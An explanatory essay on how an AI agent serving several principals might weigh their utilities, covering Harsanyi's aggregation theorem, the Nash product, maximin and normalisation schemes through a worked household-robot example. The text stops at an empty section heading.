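# Serving several principals over time: should an AI agent maximise the sum of their utilities?

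## What does it mean for one AI agent to serve several principals?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or steering a robot. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem concerns one party who delegates work to another. Most work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, has considered one agent with one principal. Some agents have several principals who want different things, so somebody has to decide how the agent should weigh the principals' wishes against each other.

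The usual answer is that the agent should combine its principals' preferences into a single objective and maximise it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this view and list it among four assumptions behind the dominant practice of alignment. The single objective is often a weighted sum, in which the agent scores how well a plan serves each principal, multiplies each score by that principal's weight, and adds the results.

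### Who the principals are

The simplest case is a couple with a household robot. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how the robot should compromise when its two owners give it conflicting commands. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) calls the owners Alice and Bob, and they are the running example here.

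*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case, a workplace assistant that takes instructions from a whole company. The chief executive tells it to stop developing new models and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 language models on this and related tasks, and found that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. Products of this kind are already on sale. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) announced a version of the company's Grok agent that a whole team can use at once, although each member's conversations stay private.

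In Critch's other, much larger case, two allied or adversarial nations must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own, perhaps in an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

In the company, the chief executive outranks the engineer, and this order of precedence settles much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues write the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, but the weights come from outside, and the assistant must first respect hard limits on whom it may obey and what it may disclose. The couple and the two nations have no such order of precedence, so they need an aggregation rule, which turns the principals' separate preferences into one ranking of plans for the agent.

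Not everyone whom an agent affects is a principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that when Claude translates a conversation for someone, that person is a principal and the other party is not. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests. The document names three types of principal (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users). It generally gives the most trust to Anthropic and the least to users, though this is not a strict hierarchy. So even a chatbot talking to one customer can have several principals.

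A related problem arises when each principal has a separate agent. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such agents, covers cases where no principal has authority over the others' agents. Resolving a disagreement then requires mutual consent, a policy agreed in advance or an arbiter. When the principals share one agent, its designer must handle their disagreements within a single objective.

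### How a plan gets a number

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot could follow any of three plans. Under plan X, it spends nearly all its time in Alice's workshop. Under plan Y, it divides its time between the workshop and Bob's garden, and under plan Z, it spends more time in the garden than under Y. If the couple cannot agree on a plan, they buy no robot. Alice likes X best, then Y, then Z, and Bob ranks them in reverse. Both prefer any of the plans to having no robot.

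An ordering like this doesn't show how much Alice prefers X to Y. We can measure that with gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains step by step. We first give two outcomes any numbers in the right order, say 0 for no robot and 12 for X. We then offer Alice a choice between Y for certain and a lottery that yields X with some probability and otherwise no robot. If she is indifferent when the chance of X is 7/12, then Y is worth 7 to her, because 7/12 of 12 is 7. If she is indifferent between Z and a 5/12 chance of X, then Z is worth 5. For Bob, we can start with 0 for no robot and 4.5 for Z. If he is indifferent between Y and an 8/9 chance of Z, and between X and a 2/9 chance of Z, then his numbers for Y and X are 4 and 1.

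This method produces a utility function U_i for principal i, which uses numbers to represent the principal's preferences, including those between gambles. It works only if the preferences meet certain conditions. A principal must be able to rank any two options, and one who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. If Alice prefers Y to Z, she must also prefer a lottery with a chance of Y to an otherwise identical lottery with the same chance of Z. No outcome may be so good or so bad that it would decide her choice however small its probability. She must also care only about the final odds, not the number of stages in the lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists for any preferences that meet these conditions, and that it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

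Temperature scales have the same freedom in their zero and unit. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale. Alice's utilities could equally be 120, 70 and 50, or 112, 62 and 42 if one also moves the zero, and they would describe the same person. Every such change preserves the ratios between differences, so on any of these scales the step from Y up to X matters to Alice two and a half times as much as the step from Z up to Y.

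A plan here can depend on what the machine observes, and the technical literature calls it a policy. Critch defines a policy as a rule that gives, for every sequence of observations and past actions, the probability that the machine takes each possible next action. "Work in the garden when it is dry and in the workshop when it rains" is one policy. Since nobody knows the weather in advance, a policy is a lottery over histories. Its value to a principal is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible history's utility times its probability. Critch also lets the machine draw a random number at the start to decide which of several policies to commit to. A coin toss between X and Z is therefore also a plan, with expected utilities of 8.5 for Alice and 2.75 for Bob.

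All this assumes that the agent knows the principals' utilities, but in practice it has to learn them from people who may gain by misleading it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns what several people want by watching them act. They showed that a person can shift the robot's compromise in their favour by acting as if their likes or dislikes were stronger than they are.

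### Valuing a stream of outcomes

A household robot works for years, so its principals receive a stream of outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, usually handles this with a reward at each time step and a discount factor. The discount factor, written gamma_i, is the number by which principal i multiplies the value of an outcome for each step of delay. If the rewards are r_0 now, r_1 at the next step and so on, the value of the stream is

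r_0 + gamma × r_1 + gamma² × r_2 + gamma³ × r_3 + …

In the standard set-up, each reward is also Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before.

A constant reward r that continues for ever has a discounted sum of r / (1 − gamma), where gamma is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Pitis works through two such streams. A reward of 0.5 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5, is worth 1.00, while a smaller reward of 0.3 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, is worth 3.00. The immediate reward makes up half of the first stream's value but only a tenth of the second's. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.1 per cent at 0.5.

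The value of a stream today equals today's reward plus gamma times the value of the stream that starts tomorrow. In the second example, that is 0.3 + 0.9 × 3.00, which is 3.00 again. An agent can therefore plan one step at a time, as long as it has a single discount factor. Utility need not be a discounted sum, and Critch's model allows any function of the whole history. But discounted sums are the usual form in reinforcement learning, and one can read the utilities of X, Y and Z this way.

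### Three aggregation rules

The utilitarian rule ranks plans by the weighted sum of utilities, w_1 × U_1 + w_2 × U_2 + …. The egalitarian rule, or maximin, ranks them by the utility of the worst-off principal. Fickinger and colleagues present both the equally weighted sum and maximin as possible objectives for a robot with several principals, then use the sum for the rest of their analysis. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties according to the utility of the next worst-off principal. Maximin ranks Z equal to a plan worth 6 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob, whereas leximin ranks the second plan higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the philosopher John Rawls endorsed leximin.

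The Nash product needs one more ingredient, the disagreement point: what each principal would get if they reached no agreement on a shared agent. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, defines the Nash rule as choosing the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point, among outcomes that leave nobody below it. For Alice and Bob the disagreement point is having no robot, which both scales put at 0. (Kıbrıs measures the egalitarian rule in gains over the disagreement point as well, which makes no difference when that point is zero for everyone.)

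| Plan | Alice | Bob | Equal-weight sum | Product of gains | Worst-off principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22.5 | **4.5** |

Maximising the sum selects X, maximising the product selects Y, and maximin selects Z. Moving from X to Y lowers Alice's gain by 5 and raises Bob's by 3, so the sum falls. But Alice's gain shrinks by about two fifths while Bob's quadruples, so the product more than doubles. Moving from Y to Z lowers Alice's gain by 2 and raises Bob's by half a unit. This reduces both the sum and the product, but maximin selects Z because it considers only the worst-off person, who is Bob under both plans. Letting the robot randomise among the three plans changes none of these choices.

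The sum can also weight the principals unequally. If the weights add up to 1, X has the highest weighted sum when Alice's weight is above 0.375, Y when it is between 0.2 and 0.375, and Z when it is below 0.2. The Pareto condition does not help to choose among the plans, because it requires the agent to prefer one plan to another if every principal does, and Alice and Bob disagree about every pair.

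### What the example leaves out

The table treats a unit of Alice's utility as comparable to a unit of Bob's. The method of gambles doesn't justify this, because it sets the zero and unit of each person's scale separately. The equal-weight sum requires a way to compare units across people, and maximin requires a way to compare levels. But rescaling either person's numbers doesn't change which option the Nash product selects.

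The principals may also discount the future differently. Pitis sees no reason to assume that Alice and Bob share a discount factor, and two nations or two generations might differ far more than a couple. If Alice's factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, the same delay reduces the value of an outcome more for Alice than for Bob, and it is unclear which factor, if either, the robot should plan with.

Finally, the principals may hold different beliefs. Expected utility depends on probabilities, so if Alice expects a wet year and Bob a dry one, they will disagree about what a plan will bring as well as about what they want from it. Pitis notes that Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument for the weighted sum, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch's two nations might well use different ones.

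### What the agent ought to do and what its principals would accept

An aggregation rule can be read as normative, describing what the agent ought to do for its principals, or as predictive, describing what the principals would agree to if they bargained over the agent. Kıbrıs draws this distinction for bargaining rules in general. John Nash, who introduced the product rule in 1950, meant it to describe the outcome that negotiators reach, and on that reading one tests it against real negotiations. Others read the same formula as an arbitrator's advice and test whether it leads the parties to desirable agreements.

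The same assumption can have a different justification under each reading. For example, both can require the chosen outcome to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. As a prediction, this rests on the idea that rational negotiators will not stop while they could still improve on the deal, whereas as a norm it is something people would want from any arbitrator.

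They also constrain each other. Suppose a designer concludes that the robot ought to follow X. Bob gets 1 from X and 0 from no robot, so he might accept, or he might hold out for Y, knowing that Alice loses far more than he does if the purchase falls through. But if Bob could rent a small gardening robot of his own, worth 2 to him, X would leave him worse off than refusing. Either party can block the purchase alone, so he would presumably refuse. Critch makes the same point about jointly owned AI systems. Unless sharing is attractive enough to every party, they will get separate machines and nobody will build the shared one, so the question of whose values it "ought" to serve is moot.

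## Why would a sum of utilities be the right rule?

People who design AI systems, and many who study group decisions, add up utilities without arguing for it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes the sum as the most commonly accepted way to find a compromise, and one that several fields use without reflection. The classical utilitarians, who held that the best outcome has the most total happiness, also gave little argument for adding. According to *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick both took it for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for it in the 1950s. The better known one starts from premises that do not involve addition.

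### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 has three premises. For an agent with several principals, they are:

1. Each principal's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, known as the expected-utility axioms.
2. The agent's own ranking of plans satisfies the same axioms.
3. Pareto indifference holds: if every principal is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.

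The second premise gives the agent a utility function of its own, U_agent. Harsanyi proved that there must then be weights w_i and a constant c such that

U_agent = c + w_1 × U_1 + w_2 × U_2 + … + w_n × U_n

The constant does not affect the ranking. Pitis points out that the same weights apply in every state and to every policy, so the agent cannot change them to favour Alice in some situations and Bob in others. The theorem also requires the shared probabilities mentioned earlier.

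The example of Alice and Bob's robot can show where the addition comes from, if we adapt a proof that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give using pieces of fruit. Having no robot counts as 0 for both people and for the agent, and plan Y is worth 7 to Alice and 4 to Bob. Suppose there is also a workshop-only plan, worth 7 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and a garden-only plan, worth 0 to Alice and 4 to Bob. We can then compare two coin tosses. The first gives Y on heads and no robot on tails. The second gives the workshop-only plan on heads and the garden-only plan on tails.

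Both tosses give Alice an even chance of 7 or 0 and Bob an even chance of 4 or 0. Each is indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference the agent is too. Since the agent values a lottery at its expected utility, half its utility for Y must equal half its utility for the workshop-only plan plus half its utility for the garden-only plan. Its utility for Y is therefore the sum of its utilities for those two plans.

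The remaining step is to show that each of these parts is proportional to the utility of the person it serves. Suppose another workshop-only plan is worth 12 to Alice. She is indifferent between the plan worth 7 and a 7/12 chance of the plan worth 12 (with no robot otherwise). Bob is indifferent too, because he gets 0 in every case. The agent must therefore be indifferent, so its utility for the first plan is 7/12 of its utility for the second. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 7, so the agent's utility for a workshop-only plan is a fixed multiple of Alice's. This multiple is her weight. The same argument gives Bob's weight, and the agent's utility for Y is 7 times Alice's weight plus 4 times Bob's.

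The proof relied on the one-sided plans, and a real robot may not have any. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. The theorem holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may fit. Expected utilities are linear in the probabilities of a lottery. By Pareto indifference, any shift of probabilities that leaves every principal's expected utility unchanged also leaves the agent's unchanged. By a standard result of linear algebra, the agent's expected utility is therefore a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities.

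The case for the sum depends on lotteries. Harsanyi also endorsed an argument without them, which Marcus Fleming had published in 1952. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, everyone else's situation has no bearing on which is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this implies that outcomes are ranked by the sum of some increasing function of each person's utility. That function could be a logarithm, and adding the logarithms of utilities ranks plans exactly as multiplying the utilities does. So the argument without lotteries doesn't rule out maximising the product. Pitis explains that once risk is included, the function has to be a straight line if the principals' utilities and the agent's all obey the expected-utility axioms.

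### How much the premises settle about the weights

Pareto indifference is a weak condition, since it applies only when every principal is indifferent. An agent that *minimised* the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities would satisfy all three premises, with Alice and Bob each given a weight of −1. So would an agent that ignored Bob by giving him a weight of 0. Pitis chose the weak condition so that an agent could give negative weight to some principals' wishes, such as a sociopath's, and added a separate condition to rule out weights of zero.

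Most people will want a stronger condition. Under strong Pareto, the agent must also prefer one plan to another whenever at least one principal prefers it and no principal prefers the other. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, also state the theorem with this condition, which guarantees that some set of positive weights represents the agent's ranking. Other sets may represent it equally well. If Alice and Bob had identical utility functions, weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 3 and −1, because only the total would matter. Once the utility scales of the agent and the principals are fixed, the weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

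Alice and Bob disagree enough for this, so the strong condition makes both weights positive, but not necessarily equal. An agent that gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1 chooses X, and one with the weights reversed chooses Z, though both satisfy every premise. The theorem is therefore compatible with any of the three plans.

### An observer who could turn out to be anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, which he first published in 1953, is meant to deliver equal weights as well. Imagine an observer who must choose a plan without knowing which of the affected people she is. She has an equal chance of being each of them, and she would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. Harsanyi held that a moral judgement is what such an observer would prefer, if she were rational. A rational observer maximises expected utility, so with n people she ranks plans by

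(U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n) / n

For Alice and Bob, this average is half the equal-weight sum, so she chooses X. Harsanyi believed that this averaging followed "without any additional ethical postulates". *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes that passage and reads him as saying that unequal weights would be irrational.

Equal chances of being Alice or Bob don't determine how much weight each person's utilities get, because the observer still has to compare being Alice with being Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that she does this by placing the top and bottom of each person's scale on a scale of her own. The distance between Alice's top and bottom on the observer's scale then acts as Alice's weight. If the observer judges one of Bob's units to be worth three of Alice's, her values become 7.5 for X, 9.5 for Y and 9.25 for Z, and she chooses Y. Everyone counts equally once their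 utilities are on one scale, but the argument gives no method for putting them there.

John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but reached a different rule. He denied that people behind the veil may use probabilities, and argued that they should follow maximin, which selects Z for Alice and Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call his grounds for excluding probabilities spurious, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes maximin as a highly non-standard decision theory. Both think that a chooser who ignores the odds is a poor model of a rational one. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed an intermediate position, in which people behind the veil may be cautious to a reasonable degree and their caution determines how much priority the worse-off positions get. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* notes that her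 work has drawn much criticism, but her work does show how much Harsanyi's result depends on the assumption that the observer maximises expected utility.

The observer argument is also purely normative. Alice and Bob know who they are, and Bob has no reason to accept X merely because he might have been Alice.

### Every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum

Every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but this is a geometric fact much weaker than Harsanyi's theorem, with which it is easily confused. We can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Lotteries between two plans fill in the straight line between their points, so the available plans form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the upper-right edge of this shape, and through any point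 on that edge we can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side. For some non-negative weights, all points on this line have the same weighted sum of utilities, and no point in the shape has a higher one. With more than two principals, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

The lotteries matter here too, because without them a plan can be Pareto optimal even though no weights make it the best. Suppose the robot had a fourth plan, worth 8 to Alice and 3 to Bob. None of X, Y and Z is at least as good as this plan for both people, yet no weights give it the highest weighted sum of the four. If the robot may randomise, however, a lottery with a 1/4 chance of X and a 3/4 chance of Y is worth 8.25 to Alice and 3.25 to Bob. Both of them prefer this lottery to the fourth plan, so the fourth plan is no longer Pareto optimal.

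A designer cannot use this fact to decide which plan is fair, because X, Y and Z are all Pareto optimal and so each maximises some weighted sum. A designer who picked Y because it has the largest product of gains could afterwards describe the robot as maximising a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for Alice and 0.7 for Bob. Another who picked Z by maximin could report weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases the designer derives the weights from a plan already chosen, so they don't justify the choice.

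Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger because the same weights must fit every choice the agent might face. Suppose Alice and Bob later choose among three plans that mirror the original ones, worth 12, 7 and 5 to Bob and 1, 4 and 4.5 to Alice. Maximin selects the last plan, which requires a weight below 0.2 for Bob. But selecting Z in the original choice required a weight below 0.2 for Alice, and the weights can't both be below 0.2 because they add up to 1. A maximin agent therefore does not maximise any fixed weighted sum, so by the theorem it must violate one of the premises.

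A rule that favours the worst-off person breaks either the independence axiom or Pareto indifference, depending on how it handles lotteries. If it maximises the lowest of the individuals' expected utilities, it breaks independence, which requires that mixing two plans with the same third prospect not change their order. If it maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off in each outcome, it breaks Pareto indifference. Both violations have serious defenders.

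### One good and a coin toss

Suppose the robot has one free afternoon and can either repair Alice's workbench or plant Bob's tree. Each of them cares only about their own job, their claims are equally strong, and having the job done is worth 1 to each. If the robot weights their utilities equally, it is indifferent between the jobs. By the independence axiom, it must then also be indifferent between choosing Alice's job, choosing Bob's and tossing a coin to decide, since the toss is a lottery between two outcomes it ranks equally.

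Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind against Harsanyi. Tossing a coin seems better than naming the winner because it gives both people a fair chance. Diamond objected only to the second premise. He argued that independence might be a sound rule for an individual's own choices but the wrong rule for choices made on behalf of several people.

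Harsanyi would not accept this division. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that the axioms are "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". In an earlier reply, he advised anyone who found the sum not egalitarian enough to give up the Pareto premise instead, though he thought this would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

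A defender of the sum can explain why the toss seems fairer, instead of just insisting on the axioms, by pointing out that people often care how a decision is made. If Bob minds losing a toss less than being passed over by the robot, then "Alice wins the toss" and "the robot names Alice" are different outcomes for him, with different utilities. The sum then favours the toss without violating independence. This seems to handle many real cases, but it fails when neither person cares about the procedure and the designer still thinks Bob is owed a fair chance. Neither person's utility function includes that concern, so the designer has to give up either independence or Pareto indifference to accommodate it.

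Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, took the first approach. They replaced independence for the group with weaker conditions and derived a rule that is quadratic in the individuals' expected utilities, so it can favour a fair lottery. For example, adding the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities to their sum gives 1 for naming either person and 1.25 for the toss.

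(One could also relax the axioms for the principals themselves. If Alice and Bob each valued an even chance of the afternoon at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the toss would be worth 1.2 in total, and an agent that added up these values would prefer it.)

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) argues against Diamond that a lottery should be judged by its possible outcomes. On this view the toss has no advantage, because one person gets the afternoon and the other gets nothing however the robot chooses. Fleurbaey also considers how to make room for fair chances. His criterion is the expected value of the "equal-equivalent", which for any outcome is the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. For example, someone who dislikes inequality might judge an outcome of 1 for one person and 0 for the other to be as good as 0.3 for both.

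This criterion conflicts with Pareto indifference at the point where Harsanyi's proof uses it. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob gets an afternoon, and another gives both of them an afternoon on heads and neither on tails. Each person has an even chance of an afternoon under either toss, so Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between the two. But only the second toss guarantees that Alice and Bob end up equal.

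| Option | Sum of expected utilities | Sum plus product | Expected equal-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Alice | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Toss: one or the other | 1 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| Toss: both or neither | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum thus takes no account of equal chances or equal results, two different things that people call fairness. Someone who cares about neither has little reason to resist Harsanyi's premises, but someone who cares about equal results should reject Pareto indifference for lotteries. Greaves counts believing that equality is intrinsically valuable as a principled reason to do so.

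### Does the sum add up welfare?

Even if all the premises are true, it is unclear what the agent is adding. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin). Harsanyi showed that the agent's ranking can be written as a sum of numbers that describe how people choose between gambles. The utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and these numbers, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, might not measure that.

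Alice's utility of 7 for plan Y may reflect her caution as well as her welfare. It comes from her indifference between Y for certain and a 7/12 chance of X. Perhaps Y gives her exactly half as much welfare as X, and she asks for better than even odds because she dislikes risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding up such utilities can amount to prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, which utilitarians reject. If utility is the square root of welfare, then two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, against about 3.2 when one has 10 units and the other none. The sum of utilities is therefore higher for the equal outcome, although total welfare is the same.

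John Weymark made a related argument in 1991, concluding that the linear form has no significance of its own. The axioms concern only how a person ranks gambles, and other numbers can represent the same ranking. If we replace each utility U_i with 2 to the power of U_i, the new numbers rank every plan and lottery in the same order, though a lottery's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. An agent that maximises the product of the new numbers behaves exactly like one that maximises the sum of the old ones. (This isn't the Nash product, which multiplies gains in the original utilities.)

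Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal answer to both points. They imagine a classical observer, who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer must then also rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If one unit of welfare moves from Bob to Alice, total welfare stays the same, so the weighted sum must too, and Alice's term must rise by as much as Bob's falls. If people's welfare levels can vary independently, this must hold wherever the two start, which is possible only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. So any agent that meets Harsanyi's premises ranks plans by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin accept as a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

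This argument depends on the assumption about lotteries. Suppose Alice would rather have 4 units of welfare for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would give her the gamble, even if it affected nobody else, and so would break the Pareto condition for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would defend rejecting their assumption. I think their result shows only that a utilitarian who also accepts Harsanyi's premises has to measure welfare by people's choices between gambles. A utilitarian who finds Alice's caution understandable may prefer to drop a premise.

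Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by denying that there was ever a precise quantity of welfare for him to miss. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say that one life went better than another, but "how much better" had no settled meaning. She compares welfare to the size of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which box is bigger by whether it fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume until somebody chooses. Harsanyi chose to measure welfare by gambles and then showed that, on this measure, the good is a sum. Greaves calls the dispute with Sen and Weymark a "semantic storm in a teacup". Her argument weakens the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to adopt his measure, since there are others, such as asking people directly which of two improvements is larger.

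Part of this dispute doesn't matter for an agent with principals. Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of preferences, and an agent that tries to satisfy Alice's and Bob's preferences doesn't need a theory of welfare. It does need one if its designer also wants it to treat equal amounts of welfare alike, whoever receives them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given Harsanyi's premises, this impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which they call incredible as a description of people. Suppose Alice's utility is the square root of her welfare and Bob's utility equals his. For the agent to be indifferent about which of them gets 4 units of welfare and which gets 1, the weight on Alice's utility must be three times the weight on Bob's. For 9 units and 1, it must be four times as large. No fixed weights satisfy both conditions, so an agent whose principals have different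 attitudes to risk cannot in general respect their own choices between gambles and also be impartial about their welfare.

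## How can one principal's utility be weighed against another's?

If we divide all of Alice's utilities by 3, plan X is worth 4 to her, Y about 2.33 and Z about 1.67. None of her preferences change, including those between gambles, but two of the three aggregation rules now select a different plan.

| Plan | Alice, divided by 3 | Bob | Equal-weight sum | Product of gains | Worst-off principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
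| X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 2.33 | 4 | **6.33** | **9.33** | **2.33** |
| Z | 1.67 | 4.5 | 6.17 | 7.5 | 1.67 |

The sum selected X and maximin selected Z on the original scale, but both now select Y. The product selects Y on either scale, because dividing Alice's gains by 3 divides every product by 3. If we divided her utilities by 10 instead, the sum would select Z. An instruction to add the utilities with equal weights therefore doesn't determine the choice until somebody decides how many of Alice's units equal one of Bob's.

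Maximin also depends on where each scale has its zero. If we add 100 to all of Bob's original utilities, Alice is the worst off under every plan, and maximin selects X. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) shows that a designer can't avoid the problem of units by adopting maximin either. Suppose we know two situations in which Alice is exactly as well off as Bob is in two of his. The distance between her two levels must equal the distance between his, and this fixes the exchange rate between their units.

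### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A simple proposal is to rescale each principal's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add them. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. If having no robot is the worst option for both people, Alice's utilities for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.58 and 0.42, and Bob's become 0.22, 0.89 and 1. Y has the highest total, at 1.47, against 1.42 for Z and 1.22 for X.

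Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this scaling from axioms. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open, and add that the ranking must not depend on which person holds which preferences. They then consider two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice: removing an option from the list should not change the ranking of the rest, and preferences about unlisted options should not matter. No rule satisfies all these requirements. Suppose the first of Arrow's conditions is relaxed, so that removing an option may change the ranking if that option was better or worse for somebody than everything else on the list. Then, given enough possible options, the only rule left is to scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over the current list. Relaxing the condition on unlisted options in a similar way leads to scaling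 over all possible options.

The result can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the list also includes plan W, under which the robot dumps scrap from the workshop on Bob's garden. W is worth 6 to Alice and −20 to Bob, so both prefer Y to it. But Bob's scale now runs from −20 to 4.5, which raises his scaled utilities for X, Y and Z to 0.86, 0.98 and 1. X now has the highest total, at 1.86 against 1.56 for Y. Alice could therefore get X, her favourite, chosen by adding W to the list.

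The measure in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) sets the ends of each person's scale using only Pareto-optimal plans. That would exclude W, since Y is better for both people. Alice could respond by raising the scrap plan's value to her to 12.1, slightly more than X. The scrap plan would then be Pareto optimal, and X would win again.

Very short lists of options cause a different problem. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. One option gives four of them 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of a disease. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If these are the only options, each child's preferred one counts as 1 and the other as 0, so the first option scores four and the second scores one. Scaling over all possible options, including some in which the other children die, reduces the value of one toy to almost nothing.

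With two options, scaling over the list amounts to a majority vote, and majority votes can produce cycles. Suppose Alice prefers C to B to A, Bob prefers A to C to B, and their lodger Carol prefers B to A to C. An agent that rescales for each pair chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every method of this type can produce such cycles. Their proof is about weighing moral theories, but it also applies to weighing people's utilities.

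MacAskill and colleagues would therefore scale each utility function once, across all the choices the agent might face. This prevents cycles and allows a particular choice to matter more to one person than to another. They admit this scaling is hard to apply, because one has to know roughly where a plan falls among all possible plans. They reply that they are defining the correct choice, not giving a procedure for finding it, but the designer of an agent needs a procedure as well.

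### Equalising the variance

Scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 uses only their highest and lowest values. Suppose there are ten possible plans. Alice values five of them at 1 and five at 0. Bob values one at 0, one at 1 and the other eight between 0.45 and 0.55. When the agent chooses among those eight, any preference of Alice's outweighs Bob's by at least ten to one.

MacAskill and colleagues instead recommend equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. To do this, one divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Alice's standard deviation is 0.5 here and Bob's is about 0.23, so the division slightly more than doubles Bob's influence relative to Alice's. Alice still prevails in most choices among the eight.

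They defend the method as a way to give everyone an equal say. Someone who was indifferent among all plans would not affect which plan has the highest total, so a person's say can be measured by how far their utilities are from being all equal. Measured as ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, but another measure of distance leads back to the 0-to-1 scale. They also consider a case where nobody knows yet which preferences the principals will have. Giving a principal a little extra weight should then raise that principal's expected utility, on the normalised scale, by the same amount whoever the principal is. Under their assumptions, only equal variance achieves this.

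Variance depends on how finely the options are divided. For the list of no robot, X, Y and Z, the standard deviations are about 4.30 for Alice and 1.92 for Bob, and Y has the highest total. Now suppose the list splits Z into twenty plans that differ only in the order in which the robot waters the flower beds. The standard deviations fall to 1.83 and 1.13, and X beats Y by 7.43 to 7.34. Bob loses the compromise, Y, because his favourite plan appears twenty times. Weighting the options by their probability would solve this, but somebody would have to supply the probabilities.

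### Judging who gains more

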